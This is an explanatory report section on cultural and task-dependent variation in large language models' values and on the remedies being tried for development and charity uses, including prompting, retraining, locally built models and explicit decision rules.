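The task affects a model's choices more than the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as preventing one death in a given region or receiving $1 million. The models faced the same choices in five settings, one with no stated task and four that involved writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, so saving a life still ranked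 above receiving money. But the exchange rate, or how much of one outcome a model treated as equal to another, was 2.47 times as high in the highest setting as in the lowest for the typical pair. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9.

A shift of that size is enough to change real decisions. If a model started from GiveWell's weight of 127 for a young child's death and that weight fell by a factor of 1.9 to 67 in another task, a cash programme that doubled consumption for 80 people would then rank above one that prevented a death. Trhlik and colleagues did not test medical or farming advice, so the size of the shift there is unknown.

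Newer models have had less scrutiny over whether they value lives equally across countries. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and others, but it measures which countries a model would prefer to see gain influence and which it trusts to do good. A model could prefer Switzerland to Nigeria on both measures and still value Swiss and Nigerian lives equally.

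### Whose survey answers the models resemble

Most researchers give models opinion surveys and compare their answers with people's. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA from two international surveys and found that their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reviews later studies that mostly agree, although in one, GPT-4's answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

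The pattern persists in 2026. The Economist gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their beliefs since 1981. According to a summary by Why Evolution Is True, most models gave secular answers that favoured personal freedom, as people in rich Western democracies do, and generally leaned further that way than those countries' own citizens. Most African and many Muslim countries lean the opposite way on both counts, so many of the people whom development programmes serve hold values furthest from the models' defaults.

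Comparing countries hides differences within them. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each, and compared the results with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, the score is

1 − (distance between the two answers / number of possible answers)

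If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These are not high, since a model that always chose the middle of the scale would score at least 0.6 with everyone.

The models matched the values of Europeans more closely if they were richer, better educated or from further west. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in this match as 15 social traits combined, including income, religion and occupation. Country and traits together explained much more than either alone. A chatbot could therefore reflect the values of a country's officials but not those of its farm labourers. The study covers only Europe, but there is little reason to expect smaller gaps in countries where poor people are less likely to be online.

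A model's own answers about values can differ from what it has learned about other people's values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models on 40 countries, and found that they describe countries' values fairly accurately but are unreliable about how those values have changed. A chatbot might therefore attribute the opinions of an older generation to a country's young women.

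The models do worse on everyday norms, such as whether a behaviour is appropriate in a given setting, than on broad values. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that they understated the differences between societies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5's estimates of how societies differ correlated only about 0.3 with the survey results. Models may do better on broad values partly because the World Values Survey is famous. Wightman and colleagues warn that models have probably memorised its questions and published results. A charity that asks a model about local customs is asking about something closer to everyday norms. Models also simulate people in richer and better-governed countries more accurately, according to *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026).

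All these results depend on a model's survey answers being meaningful. Khan and colleagues showed that, in models from 2024 and early 2025, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words often moved answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found more stability, at least in decisions, because new wording moderately changed the values models reported but barely affected what they chose in concrete scenarios. The westward lean has now appeared in too many surveys to be an accident of wording. But an exact score for one model and one country is much less reliable, as is any guess about what that model would tell a farmer.

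### What developers say, and whom they have asked

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the rules they want their models to follow. In its current constitution, from January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to handle disagreements between ethical traditions by favouring cooperation, compromise and terms that a wide range of people could accept. This is close to the overlapping consensus that Gabriel proposed. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. Both companies let organisations that build on their models change many of the defaults, within limits. A charity can therefore set many of the values itself, and the company's defaults apply to the rest. Neither company specifies in these rules how much income a year of health is worth.

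Both companies have asked the public to help choose their models' values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 people, all in the United States, to propose principles for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. The public's principles and Anthropic's own constitution overlapped by about half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well on tests of maths and general knowledge. The model was used only for research, but Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

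In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025, it had more than 1,000 people from around the world rank answers to contested requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI made some of the changes participants seemed to want and rejected others, such as allowing political messages tailored to particular groups.

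The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues have a wider reach. Each round asks roughly 1,000 people in more than 60 countries what they hope for and fear from AI. That averages fewer than 17 people per country, too few to show what Kenyans think, let alone what Kenyan herders think. The project uses the answers to design tests of AI models, but no developer has to act on them.

These exercises have led to small but real changes. But the companies chose the questions in their own exercises and decided which results to adopt, so participants were consulted but had no power to stop a system. The exercises also mostly concerned how an assistant should behave in conversation, so people who want more weight on clinics than on cash had no obvious way to say so.

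### Telling the model about local values

The simplest remedy is to mention the country in the prompt. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, including Kenya, India and Egypt. They measured the gap between a model's answers and local people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked the questions in English with nothing added, the gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced the gap, so a negative number means the model's answers moved further from local opinion.

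| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Says where the user is from | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Asks the model to answer as a local person | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Asks the model to predict a local person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Translation alone did almost nothing, or made things worse. Asking the model to predict local opinion worked best for three of the four models, but GPT-5.4's gap fell only from 0.343 to 0.270. Gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on trust in institutions and democracy. A builder who wants a chatbot to consider local opinion should probably first ask it, in a separate step, to predict that opinion, instead of just telling it where the user lives.

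Earlier attempts did worse. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, the models' answers differed from real people's answers about six times as much, on average, as different countries' answers differed from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as much, so real answers from another country would still, on average, have been a better guide than the model's.

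Builders can also tell a model which moral rule to follow. Roth (2026) reports in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* on an experiment by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim that used dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. GPT-4 kept choosing the greatest total benefit even when told to decide by moral duties. A later OpenAI model, o3-mini, followed that instruction but did not balance duties against benefits when asked to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers. These are mostly old models, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But a ministry that writes "let nobody fall below the minimum, then help as many people as possible" is asking for this kind of balance, and it should test whether the model follows the instruction.

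### Retraining the model or building another

Retraining changes the model more deeply. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* found that further training in particular languages made models better on average at simulating the people who speak them, but the gains were uneven across languages, countries and questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes retraining models on survey answers from the kinds of people they represent worst. This method requires survey data, but the latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 64 countries, and the researchers had to use Slovakia as a stand-in for one of its neighbours. A charity could hardly use this method for an ethnic group that no survey has reached.

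Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and this reduced its political bias, even on questions outside the training data. They drew profiles of citizens from the American census and used a language model to simulate their preferences. The experiment shows that developers can move a model towards a chosen set of values, but not that any real people hold those values. Because models flatten differences between societies, a simulated assembly of Malawian villagers would be a bad substitute for a real one.

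Some people would rather build models locally. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes a test by Lelapa AI, a South African company, in which models built by native-language teams were much better than ChatGPT at picking out names in Zulu text. ChatGPT 3.5 scored zero for translation. Current models are far better, and the test measured language skills rather than values. But a chatbot has to understand a question before it can answer it in line with the asker's values, and a test like Samiksha could show whether a local model now gives better local advice.

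A locally owned model may not reflect local values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that American moral values persist in Chinese models, perhaps because developers everywhere train on much of the same text. The Economist, however, found that DeepSeek's model supported the Chinese government's position on Taiwan's independence. Local developers seem to change the answers that they or their government care about and leave the rest mostly unchanged. A state-backed model in Myanmar, for example, might be fluent in Burmese but still refuse to use the name Rohingya.

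### The majority's answer every time

A model can match a country's average opinion perfectly and still leave out minority views. Suppose 62% of a country's people think daughters should inherit land and 38% think they should not. On the measure that Wedgwood and colleagues use, a model that answers yes is 0.38 away from the population, and one that answers no is 0.62 away. A model gets the best possible score by giving the majority's answer every time. If instead half the people choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5, a model that matches the average answers 3, which nobody chose.

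Developers could train a model to reproduce the whole spread of opinion, so that it says no to 38% of the people who ask. That would be fairer to the minority as a group, but it would be absurd for the woman asking about her inheritance to get the wrong answer by chance. She needs to know what the law says and what her options are. If most of her neighbours think the land should go to her brothers, a model with the liberal defaults of a rich country may well serve her better than one tuned to local opinion. So bringing a model's answers closer to a country's opinions is not always an improvement, and somebody still has to decide which local views a chatbot should follow and which rights it should protect regardless.

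For dividing money or phone calls, the safest remedy is to have a separate, explicit rule make the trade-off instead of the language model, as the Social Choice Language Model did in simulations with ARMMAN's data. A weight of 127 written into the rule stays at 127 whether the system is drafting a news article or a budget. The language model can still do harm, because it writes the options the rule chooses from and may not include any that would help herders, for example.

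Advice is harder to handle this way because nobody can write a formula for every question a farmer might ask. A builder can at least require the chatbot to explain what each choice puts at risk and ask the farmer which risk matters more before recommending anything. This takes longer, and some farmers will just want an answer, but most can estimate better than any model how many bad harvests their family could survive.
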